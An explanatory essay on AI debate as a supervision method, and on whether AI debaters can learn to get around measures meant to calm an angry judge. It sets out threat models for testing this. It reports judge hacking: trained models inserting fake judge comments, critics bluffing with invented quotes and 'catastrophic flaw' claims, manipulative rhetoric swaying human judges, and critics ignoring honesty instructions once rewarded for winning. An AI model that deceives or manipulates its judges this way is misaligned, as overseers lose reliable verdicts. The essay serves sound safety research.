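# How AI Debaters Can Adapt to Measures That Calm a Judge, and How to Test for It

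## AI debate and the three measures meant to calm a judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the debate and decides who wins, and training rewards the winner. The judge does not need to be able to answer the question alone. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so ideally the judge only has to settle the small point they still disagree on.

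AI debate is only as good as its verdicts, and a judge who is angry or disgusted may give a poor one. A designer can add a protective measure: a delay before the verdict, an instruction to take a detached view, or a reminder to think about accuracy. But training debaters against a judge who uses such a measure will favour any speeches that win in spite of it. Whether such speeches exist, and how a designer could find out, are open questions.

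### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, sets out the method. Both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning. The judge follows written instructions, such as to reward whichever debater said "the most useful true thing". After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

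"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped there would pick Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. A complete treatment of the question would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one branch. The proposal assumes that strong debaters will choose the branch that decides the question.

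AI debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They think experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in any particular setting.

They also give a mathematical argument for why an opponent helps. Replace the judge with a fast computer program H that labels statements true or false. On its own, H can settle only questions that are easy to compute. If one AI system may supply supporting evidence x, then H can also settle questions that are hard to solve but easy to check. Now let an opponent answer with a statement y. Alice can win on question q only if

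∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, only if there is some x that survives every possible y. More alternating turns extend the reach further. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play answers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy only. It assumes perfect players and a program H suited to the problem, and if H is wrong in some regular way, perfect play will exploit the error as readily as it exploits the truth.

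Their one experiment with AI debaters shows both effects, as debate made the judge much more accurate overall but concentrated its errors where it was weakest. The judge was an image classifier that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, committed to different digits, and took turns revealing pixels, three each. The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the debates. The judge's mistakes with random pixels were fairly scattered, but successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, because a liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed the clustering to a quirk of the rules, which let debaters reveal only the inked parts of the image.

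In that experiment, the researchers decided in advance which debater would lie. The original proposal lets debaters choose their own answers, and even agree. Most later experiments assign opposed answers to ensure that one debater lies, so that researchers can test whether lies succeed.

### The judge as the bottleneck

Irving and colleagues also tried an informal version with people, in which two players who could see a photograph argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog. They found it extremely difficult to lie. They conceded that a reader could accept this and still doubt that debate works on complex moral questions: "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" They suggested picking a subject on which people judging alone are prone to bias, and then testing whether the bias changes as the debate grows from one step to two or three.

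"AI safety via debate" lists belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's existing beliefs instead of by its logic, among its reasons to worry about the method. The possible remedies it lists include majority votes, practice and better instructions for judges. Two of the studies it cites linked belief bias to time pressure, another did not, and one found, counterintuitively, that strong negative emotions reduced it. The paper adds that the best debaters would probably learn to influence the judge's bias themselves, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and would hurt otherwise. The same reasoning applies to protective measures, because in training a debater's best speech depends on all the facts about the judge, including any waiting period or extra instruction.

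The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, now treats the weaknesses of human judges as a central problem. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that making an AI system behave as people want depends on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing the finished system. Supervision therefore has to stay reliable even as the systems outgrow unaided human expertise. The paper names five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and checks that demand expertise the supervisor lacks. A debate about a moral choice faces at least two of these, since the judge may be biased and the values are in dispute.

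In a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that when a judge errs systematically, debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's "cognitive blind spots". In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use the term "judge hacking" for cases like this, where a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Voudouris proposes juries of several judges as a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors' errors are largely independent, but they can amplify a bias that the jurors share. Most jurors would probably feel the same anger on behalf of a sick child.

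### A hospital's choice

Suppose a hospital has money for either a costly treatment for one child, whose name the judge knows, or a prevention programme that should save ten lives, among people nobody can yet identify. One debater argues for the treatment and the other for the programme. They also disagree about what the programme's trial found, which anyone can check in the trial report. The debater for the programme says that deaths fell, and the debater for the treatment says that they did not.

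The choice and the fact are separate disputes, but a judge's feelings about one can affect their judgment of the other. A judge who is furious that a hospital would abandon a child may be readier to believe that the trial failed, and a judge who is angry at the thought of ten preventable deaths may accept a glowing account of the trial too quickly.

### Moral outrage

Moral outrage is anger mixed with disgust at a perceived moral wrong. Salerno and Peter-Hagene tested this definition in two studies in *The Interactive Effect of Anger and Disgust in Moral Outrage and Judgments*. In one, 102 people read about either a sexual assault or the picketing of military funerals. Each emotion predicted outrage only in readers who also reported feeling the other fairly strongly.

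In the other study, 118 students acted as jurors and saw a 20-minute presentation adapted from a real murder case, including photographs of the victim's wounds. Jurors who felt more disgust reported more outrage, and those who reported more outrage were more confident that the defendant was guilty. Anger was linked to the verdict in the same way, but only when jurors also felt at least moderate disgust. Salerno and Peter-Hagene suggest that both emotions make people feel certain and process information less thoroughly. The researchers measured the jurors' emotions but didn't manipulate them, so the link between outrage and verdict is a correlation, and jurors might have felt more outrage because they were already convinced of the defendant's guilt.

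Psychologists disagree about which emotions make up outrage, and some treat it as plain anger. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* reports that anger tracked moral judgements more closely than disgust did, and that disgust lost much of its link to them once the analysis controlled for anger. This is a reason to record both emotions when testing a debate, because a measure that lowers one may not lower the other.

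Outrage is a particular problem when a question has no answer key. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative styles of argument sway human judges. It could separate influence from correctness because its debates concerned detective stories with known culprits. The hospital's choice has no known right answer, so if a judge sides with the child after an angry speech and with the programme after a calm one, a researcher learns that the speech made a difference, but not which verdict was better. An earlier paper from Carro's group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), had the same limit because its debates were on subjective questions, which left no way to evaluate the judge's accuracy.

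One response is to keep debate away from such questions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) do this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. They restrict the system to research questions about AI and exclude value judgements. They reason that random errors by judges should average out over training, so the danger is systematic error, for instance from claims "playing on human biases or emotions". Where nobody can verify the answer, they propose checking whether verdicts look roughly reasonable and whether judges show known biases, but they admit that this would miss biases nobody has identified.

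The restriction may not last long. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that alignment research contains many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A moral debate is at least as fuzzy. The disputed trial partly avoids this problem. If a judge gets the trial's result wrong after an inflammatory speech, a researcher can count the error, whatever anyone thinks about the choice between the child and the programme.

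Outrage is not always a mistake. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan defends the view that anger can be a fitting response to a wrong, as grief is to a loss, even if its effects are bad on balance. If the hospital had promised the child the treatment and then quietly withdrawn the offer once the family had given up other options, a judge who felt outrage on learning this would be responding to something that bears on the decision. A measure that suppressed that outrage might also remove a good reason from the judge's deliberation, so a fall in outrage is not by itself evidence of a better verdict.

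### The three measures

The delay is a fixed period that the judge must wait after reading the whole debate and before giving a verdict. It is meant to let the judge's initial anger and disgust subside so that they affect the verdict less.

The self-distancing instruction is to consider the case as a detached observer would. In the hospital debate, the judge might try to see the choice as someone with no connection to the child or the hospital would. The aim is to reduce the influence of the judge's own emotional reaction while keeping the facts in view.

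The accuracy prompt is a short reminder to consider whether claims are true. It is meant to make a judge pause over statements such as the two accounts of the trial and focus on whether they are correct rather than how they feel.

### Where the direct evidence stands

There seems to be no published experiment in which debaters were told about any of these three measures and then allowed to adapt. An initial literature search and a repeat search in late 2026 both found none. The repeat search was a single query on the preprint server arXiv for papers since June 2025. It did not cover PubMed or the wider web, so it could have missed a relevant study in a psychology journal.

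None of the closest experiments fully tests whether debaters adapt to measures that calm a judge. Liu and colleagues did not test a delay before the verdict, a self-distancing instruction or an accuracy prompt. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on questions about science and technology. They recorded the judges' prior beliefs but did not disclose them to the debaters, who therefore could not tailor their speeches to those beliefs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe work at Google DeepMind in which AI models adapted to an AI judge during training by learning to fool it. Adding a debate opponent reduced the problem. However, an AI judge is a doubtful stand-in for an outraged person.

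The value of the measures for this purpose is uncertain even if debaters don't adapt. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists as an open problem whether more time to reflect helps or hurts when people rate AI outputs, given that slower raters also produce less training data. A delay may do little for the judge, and if it does help, the benefit may shrink against an informed debater, one that knows about the delay from being told or from training. Separating these possibilities requires testing the same measure against debaters with and without that knowledge.

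## Evidence that judges are swayed by style and that trained debaters exploit it

Testing a protective measure against debaters who know about it takes time and paid judges, so a designer will first want to know whether the threat is real. It is real only if style can change a verdict when the facts stay the same, and if debaters discover such styles without being told to. In recent experiments, rhetoric swayed human judges of detective stories, which supports the first point, and trained AI models fooled AI judges of mathematics, which supports the second. None of these experiments trained debaters against human judges or used moral questions.

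### Rhetoric in detective stories

The best evidence on human judges comes from the Brown University experiment of October 2026. For each of four short detective stories, Liu and colleagues had one AI debater accuse the culprit and another accuse the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. The judge had not read the story. Each debater gave an account of the facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal, and could interpret the evidence freely but not invent any.

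The researchers then had an AI model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four tactics. Anchoring changes where information appears, so that an early impression colours what follows. Verbosity adds length and an extra supporting reason. Jargon replaces plain wording with technical or legal language that adds no substance, and the last tactic builds in logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options. Each tactic helped the culprit's accuser in some debates and the innocent suspect's accuser in others:

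4 stories × (1 plain debate + 4 tactics × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 debates.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. To measure the effect of the tactics, Liu and colleagues modelled the probability P that a judge sides with the first speaker:

logit P = α + βX,

where X is 1 if the first speaker used a tactic, −1 if the second speaker did, and 0 if neither did. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and a positive β means that tactics win votes. The shift in percentage points is then

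Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)],

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Δ came to 8.6 points in favour of the manipulated side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Since Δ is half the difference between the two manipulated cases, moving a tactic from one debater to the other changed a debater's chance of winning by about 17 points.

The estimated effects of the four tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but only a fraction of the judges saw each tactic, and no single effect was statistically significant. A designer can conclude that this general kind of rhetoric sways people, but not which tactic sways them most.

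The 8.6-point figure is hard to apply elsewhere because of how the debates were selected. Liu and colleagues showed every rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They regenerated the debates that failed this test. The figure therefore describes speeches that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and ordinary speeches in the same styles might have a smaller effect. But training selects effective speeches far more thoroughly than this test did, so the figure could be too low for a trained debater.

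The researchers also left the opponent's speeches as they were in the plain debate, so its rebuttal answered the original argument rather than the rewritten one. Debate relies on opponents to point out tactics like this, and an opponent who could see the rewritten argument might have done so.

Pointing out the bias to judges might well help. After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked the judges whether they had noticed any bias. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. But some judges may have called a side biased because they had just voted against it. Only 11% could name the tactic, and their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the other judges.

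Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. They chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as a substantial order effect, but they never reversed the order within a story. The accuracy figures for each order come from a different pair of stories, and one pair may have been easier. An experiment on protective measures would need to run every case in both orders, or an effect of order could be mistaken for an effect of the measure.

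Of the 242 judges who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on matters such as motive or opportunity. This is only a correlation, since better detectives may also prefer physical evidence, but it is a reason to try directing judges towards claims they can check.

### When debate helps a biased judge

Debate does not necessarily leave judges worse off, even though rhetoric can move them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to assess factual claims about the disease, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each judge gave a first verdict, then questioned either two AI debaters over three rounds or a single AI adviser, which argued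 for the right answer half the time.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both groups gained about seven points from debate. The difference between debate and a single adviser was largest among judges with mainstream views, who switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of sessions with debate.

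These results are compatible with those from the detective stories, because debate can improve judges' opinions on average and still favour the more manipulative side. Rahman and colleagues measured whether a debate improves on a judge's first opinion, whereas Liu and colleagues measured how much one side can gain by manipulation.

In the COVID-19 experiment, two AI raters agreed that the debaters brought conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of cases and rarely used stories or appeals to empathy. But Rahman and colleagues had prompted an ordinary language model to argue from sources, not trained it to win. Training a debater on verdicts would reward other tactics over evidence if they worked better.

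One part of this work comes close to testing informed debaters. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and shared this information with the debaters in only some debates. The AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had the information and 77.3% when they did not. Informing the debaters did not visibly reduce accuracy, perhaps because the truthful debater could use the information too. But the debaters had not trained on these judges' verdicts, and they were told about the judges' beliefs, not about a protective measure. The result shows that informing both debaters need not favour the liar, but it provides little evidence about what happens after training.

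Judges can also mislead themselves when no debater is involved. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from an AI model they knew was usually right, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Afterwards they were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent their confidence in wrong answers from rising. Ten people who researched the same questions without first seeing an AI answer did about as well as the freelancers, with 73% correct.

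A judge who leans towards one answer may use a delay to find support for it, and a judge who is furious with the hospital already leans strongly. The comparison with these participants is imperfect because they were searching for evidence, while a delay is meant to let a feeling pass.

In another experiment, with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues had half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning an AI model. The arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but participants who read them did better on questions the model had got wrong. That second finding came from an exploratory analysis, but it fits the main hope behind debate, that an opposing argument helps most when the judge would otherwise trust a mistake. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues add that their null results apply only to the simple methods they tried and provide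 little evidence about AI supervision in general.

### What debaters learn in training

The researchers specified the tactics in the detective debates, whereas tactics emerged through training in the Google DeepMind experiment of August 2026. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a game in which one AI model plays two roles. As the solver, it writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and as the critic, it argues that the solution is wrong. A smaller, fixed AI judge rules eight times per debate on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward r is the share of rulings in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. For comparison, the researchers trained a solver with the same judge and no critic.

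They chose mathematics because they could check every verdict against a known answer, which they kept out of the training. They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepted, TN the number of wrong answers it rejected, FP the number of wrong answers it accepted, and FN the number of correct answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. If reward rises during training while this score falls, the model is learning to fool the judge.

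That happened to the solver without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's reliability fell steadily. The solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

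With a critic, the judge's reliability held steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic, and then stayed near its peak. A solver trained directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The two-point gain is modest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider the lasting accuracy more important because, without an answer key, nobody can tell when a solver's accuracy has passed its peak and training should stop.

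In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers restored the balance by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their own summary of the work that even under these limits, the critic used bold type and capitals and insisted that the solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". With the 150-word limit, it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game.

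A critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error that the judge needs to understand. The researchers also had to design the limits for a particular weakness, the judge's preference for length, which they discovered only by watching a run fail. They now think judge hacking is probably the default result of training with debate unless the rules restrict the players.

Asking the critic to be honest did not help. It was told either to confirm correct solutions and raise only important errors, or to make the strongest case against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way under both instructions. Designers should therefore not count on an instruction to argue fairly once a debater's reward depends on winning.

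Brown-Cohen and Kenton also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic easily swayed this judge by bluffing: it invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When the researchers let the solver reply, its accuracy recovered to nearly its level with the normal judge. The solver's replies also contained capitals and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Allowing a reply can therefore improve verdicts even when it worsens the tone of the debate.

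Training does not always preserve the judge's reliability. Brown-Cohen and Kenton contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a solver and a critic in a similar way on easier mathematics. The solver again became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse over time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems before training and had a tight limit on the length of its reasoning. They used harder problems, which left both roles with skills to learn. The difference in difficulty is a plausible explanation, but it remains a guess because the two experiments also used different models and judges.

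For designers, this contrast means that a better final answer does not prove the debate was honest. After training, DeepMind's method keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the rest of the debate, so a dishonest critic is tolerable as long as it makes the solver more careful. But a hospital that acts on the debate's verdict will make the wrong choice if spurious objections defeat a sound case.

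### How far a judge can be fooled

Some judges are much easier to fool than others. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether the safest judge is the one with the greatest lead over the models it judges, using 12 pairings of small AI models with AI judges. The models solved school mathematics problems and earned reward when the judge accepted their answers. No critic took part, so the results concern judge hacking in general, not debate.

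The judges accepted more and more answers, but the models' accuracy hardly improved. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance rate on unseen problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. No pairing gained more than four points of accuracy at any stage. Most of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. For example, one of the strongest judges accepted a solution in which the model correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

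Wang measured how deeply each judge was fooled as the rise in its acceptance of wrong answers, divided by the largest rise possible. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training began tended to be fooled less (rank correlation −0.69 over the 12 pairings, interval −0.94 to −0.14). Across model families, size was a poor guide to how deeply a judge was fooled. Judges of about the same size from three developers ended up at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

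How quickly judges succumbed was harder to explain. If this depended on the judge's lead over the model, a judge with a larger lead should take longer to succumb. But in a comparison that Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead succumbed 3.5 times sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's own ability from that of its lead. Nearly all of Wang's judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, a relation that would be reversed when supervising more capable AI systems.

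A discerning judge also has to use the help that an opponent offers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran debates between untrained AI models on coding and logic tasks and found that debate helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, treating the critique as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Researchers could therefore record how a judge handles a disputed claim as well as which side it picks, such as whether the judge in the hospital debate opened the trial report.

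### From mathematics and detective stories to moral questions

The incentive to exploit a judge should carry over to moral questions. In every setup the DeepMind team tried, a solver trained without an opponent learned to fool the AI judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward will find flaws in that source unless something else prevents it. That reasoning doesn't depend on the questions being mathematical, and it would also apply to a judge who always waits before giving a verdict.

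Tricks that a debater learns in one case may also transfer easily to others. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compared the rewards that models earned on their training problems with those on new problems, and found a much smaller gap when the reward came from an AI judge than when it came from the true answers. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may be much the same for every question, whereas mathematical skill is specific to the problem. If people's reactions to a moral wrong are similarly consistent, a debater that learned to provoke them in one case could do so in others, but no experiment has tested this.

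The size of the effect on human judges probably won't carry over to emotional appeals. The tactics in the detective debates were unemotional, and the cases gave judges little to be angry about because Liu and colleagues excluded stories about serious crime to spare participants discomfort. An inflammatory speech about a dying child might shift verdicts by much more than 8.6 points. It might also shift them by less, because a judge may notice an emotional appeal more readily than a well-placed fact and discount it.

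The tricks that work on AI judges may also differ from those that work on people. A remark disguised as the judge's own comment may fool an AI judge, but a person knows what they have and haven't said. Capitals and bold type may strike a human reader as signs of a weak case. The weaknesses of AI and human judges seem to overlap somewhat, since speeches that Liu and colleagues selected because they swayed AI models also swayed people. They did not test unselected speeches for comparison, so the extent of the overlap is unknown.

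Debaters are also unlikely to train directly on human verdicts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to supply most rewards in future training, because people cannot read and judge long pieces of work fast enough. A debater that faces a hospital's ethics committee would then have practised on an AI stand-in, and might know about a delay meant to calm the committee only because someone mentioned it. It could still adapt, but it would have to rely on general knowledge of how people reason and cool down, rather than on thousands of human verdicts from training.

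The biggest problem with moving to moral questions is that they have no answer key, so a debater could learn to exploit a judge's anger without any drop in measured accuracy. An opponent may also help the judge less. A critic can point to a definite error in a flawed proof, but an argument for choosing one child over ten strangers, or the reverse, may contain none. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect that an AI judge would have much more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

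Testing for this threat therefore matters most when debaters have been trained to win and someone will act on the verdict. It matters less for untrained debaters who argue from sources, as in the COVID-19 debates. In either case, the hospital's disputed trial is a better first test than the moral choice because it has a checkable answer.

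## Specifying what the debaters know and what counts as defeating a measure

Before testing whether debaters can get around a measure, a designer needs a threat model, which is a written statement of what the debaters know, which of them is lying, and what result would count as defeating the measure. Without one, two teams could test the same delay before the verdict and reach opposite conclusions, because one warned its debaters in a single sentence while the other trained them for weeks against judges who wait.

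### Four levels of knowledge

An uninformed debater knows nothing about the measure, and its speeches suit a judge who reads the debate and votes at once. Another debater may know that the judge has some protection against outrage, but not whether it is a delay, an instruction or a reminder. A briefed debater knows the measure's wording and timing, for example that the judge will wait ten minutes after the last speech. A trained debater has argued many times before a judge who uses the measure, and has learned from its rewards which speeches still win.

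A debater briefed on a ten-minute wait has to predict what the wait does to people, and may predict wrongly. A trained debater may have learned the wait's effects without ever seeing a description of it. In the Google DeepMind experiment, for example, the solver learned from reward alone that faking comments from the judge would win. So training the debaters might change the verdicts even if briefing them does not.

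The threat model should also specify whether a trained debater practised on people or on an AI judge, because a debater that has learned to beat an AI judge's simulated delay may have learned nothing about how waiting affects people.

Leaving the measure out of a debater's prompt does not guarantee that the debater is unaware of it. A language model may have been trained on text about debate protocols, and may guess that a judge in a moral dispute has been told to stay calm. The speeches that can most safely be treated as uninformed are those the debaters prepared for a judge with no measure, before anyone mentioned one.

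### Which debater is lying

In a case where the hospital's trial did find that deaths fell, the debater for the child's treatment is lying about the trial. If every test case were like this, a measure that merely made judges less sympathetic to the child would appear to make them more accurate. A designer can avoid this by including as many cases where the trial did not find that deaths fell and the debater for the prevention programme is lying.

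The honest debater can also use knowledge of the measure. If it knows that the judge will wait, it can point to the page of the trial report that lists the deaths and suggest reading it while waiting. In the COVID-19 debates, telling both debaters about the AI judges' beliefs left accuracy almost unchanged. In the most realistic test, both debaters know about the measure, since both would normally train under the same rules. Informing only the liar makes the test harsher, which is useful if one side might learn of the measure by accident.

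It also matters whether the honest debater has to know how the liar has adapted. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for theoretical debate protocols. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that some reply beats each dishonest strategy, and that reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways. In the paper's own protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that an honest debater does well by following the same plan whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable and tractable. No comparable guarantee exists for debates with an angry judge, so a designer should not assume that an honest debater will find the right reply to a new tactic just because one exists.

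### The designer moves first

The designer chooses the protocol, and the debaters then choose speeches to suit it. Economists call this a leader-follower game. If m is the measure and s(m) is the pair of speeches that the debaters settle on once they know m, the designer wants the m that minimises

E(m, s(m)),

where E is the judge's rate of error. A test with old speeches measures something else, E(m, s(none)), because the debaters wrote those speeches for a judge with no measure.

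In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) similarly separate what a designer generally can't change, such as the facts of the world, from the rules the designer can choose, such as when the debate ends and how it rewards the debaters. They recommend treating the judge as part of those rules instead of as a third player. On this view, adding a delay changes the game even though the question and the evidence stay the same.

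Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, analysed debate as a way for an uninformed listener to extract information from two informed debaters with opposing positions. Their later work on a single speaker shows how announcing a rule in advance can help a liar. Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, open with a man who was turned away from a full bar in Tel Aviv. He recalled not knowing "which of the possible lies to tell" until the hostess explained that, with the bar full, he could get in only if he was meeting a friend inside. He then said that he was.

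In the model, a listener announces a set of conditions and commits to accepting any speaker whose answers satisfy them. The listener cannot check whether the answers are true. A speaker whose true answers pass tells the truth. Otherwise the speaker looks for a condition that the true answers violate, changes the offending answer as the condition requires, and checks whether the new answers pass. If no such change works, the speaker tells the truth.

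The wording of the conditions can then matter as much as their content. In one of the paper's examples, an employer wants people with the same attitude, positive or negative, to three scenarios. There are eight types of candidate, one for each possible set of true answers, and only two deserve to pass. The employer can word the conditions in three ways that all accept the same answers. If the second and third answers must match the first, every candidate can see what to change, and all eight types pass. If the second must match the first and the third must match the second, six types pass. In the third version, the scenarios form a circle, and whenever two neighbouring answers differ, the next answer round must match the later of the two. A candidate whose true answers are mixed and who follows this rule moves from one mixed set of answers to another, in what Glazer and Rubinstein call a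 "circle of lies", so only the two deserving types pass.

This protection depends on the speaker's limited ability to search. A fully rational speaker would find an acceptable lie under any wording. Glazer and Rubinstein tested their assumption online with people who had taken a course in game theory. The participants first answered three harmless questions, about their bedtime, favourite cake and date of birth. They then saw a set of rules that their answers had to satisfy to enter a lottery for $100, and answered again. With rules designed to trap liars in a circle, 81% of those whose first answers satisfied the rules passed, but so did 34% of those whose first answers did not. With two other sets of rules, 36% and 45% of the people whom the model expected to fail still passed. In the first of these experiments, the people who passed despite the model's prediction took a median of 317 seconds,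 compared with 125 for successful participants who could tell the truth.

These pass rates probably understate what a trained debater could do, because it has thousands of attempts instead of five minutes. AI debate has two safeguards that the lottery lacked: an opponent can contest a false statement about the hospital's trial, and the judge can open the report. Neither helps much against an appeal to anger that contains no false statement. A designer might also keep the measure secret or vary it at random, but should first find out what happens under a threat model in which the debaters know it.

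### Evidence that people provoke anger when it pays

The leader-follower game assumes that a debater will use the judge's anger if doing so helps it win. There is some evidence that people use a rival's anger this way. Gneezy and Imas (2014), in *Materazzi effect and the strategic use of anger in competitive interactions*, found that people were more likely to anger opponents when anger would harm the opponents' performance.

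Live Science's *Getting Others Mad May Be a Winning Strategy* describes the two experiments. In one, 140 male students competed in pairs for $5 to see who could squeeze a device harder. Between rounds, one man in each pair could give the other up to 20 minutes of dull, unpaid work, earning 50 cents for every five minutes he assigned. Men who learned of a 20-minute assignment just before the second round squeezed harder, but men who learned of it ten minutes earlier did not. In the other, 120 male students played a computerised duel in which waiting to shoot was an advantage. Of those who had just learned they faced the full 20 minutes of work, 70% shot first, compared with 25% of those with less work.

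Anger therefore helped a rival in the contest of strength and hurt him in the duel, and the men who assigned the work tended to assign more of it in the duel. There, 63% of rivals received the full 20 minutes and 6% received none, compared with 45% and 20% in the contest of strength. Assigning the full 20 minutes gained a man 28 cents on average in the duel and cost him $1.45 in the contest of strength. Many men still assigned the maximum in the contest of strength, perhaps because of the immediate payment or because they misjudged the work's effect.

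Timing may also have affected the choice to anger an opponent. *Men Anger Opponents on Purpose* (Dell'Amore, 2014) reports that men recognised it was unwise to anger a rival who would have no chance to cool off before the contest of strength. If so, they took the waiting period into account when deciding whether to provoke someone, much as an informed debater might. But they were provoking a competitor, not a judge, and had no facts to argue about. The participants were also all men. Gneezy defended this choice by saying that women's emotions vary more, but the anthropologist Kathryn Clancy disputed it. The experiments show that people respond to the incentive, but they don't show that an outraged judge is easy to steer.

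### Measuring what adaptation costs

Judge error is the share of debates in which the judge chooses the wrong answer. Earlier theoretical work on debate uses similar measures. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, the listener looks for the rules that minimise the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. Kovařík and Carey define debate error more generally, as the distance between the winning answer and the true one, which can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

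The researcher has to know the right answers, but the judge must not. Carro and colleagues took care to meet this condition in their debates on scientific discoveries, so that they could attribute any gain in accuracy to the debate rather than to the judge's prior knowledge. For the hospital, suitable questions would be about what various trials found, and the debaters would have access to the trial reports.

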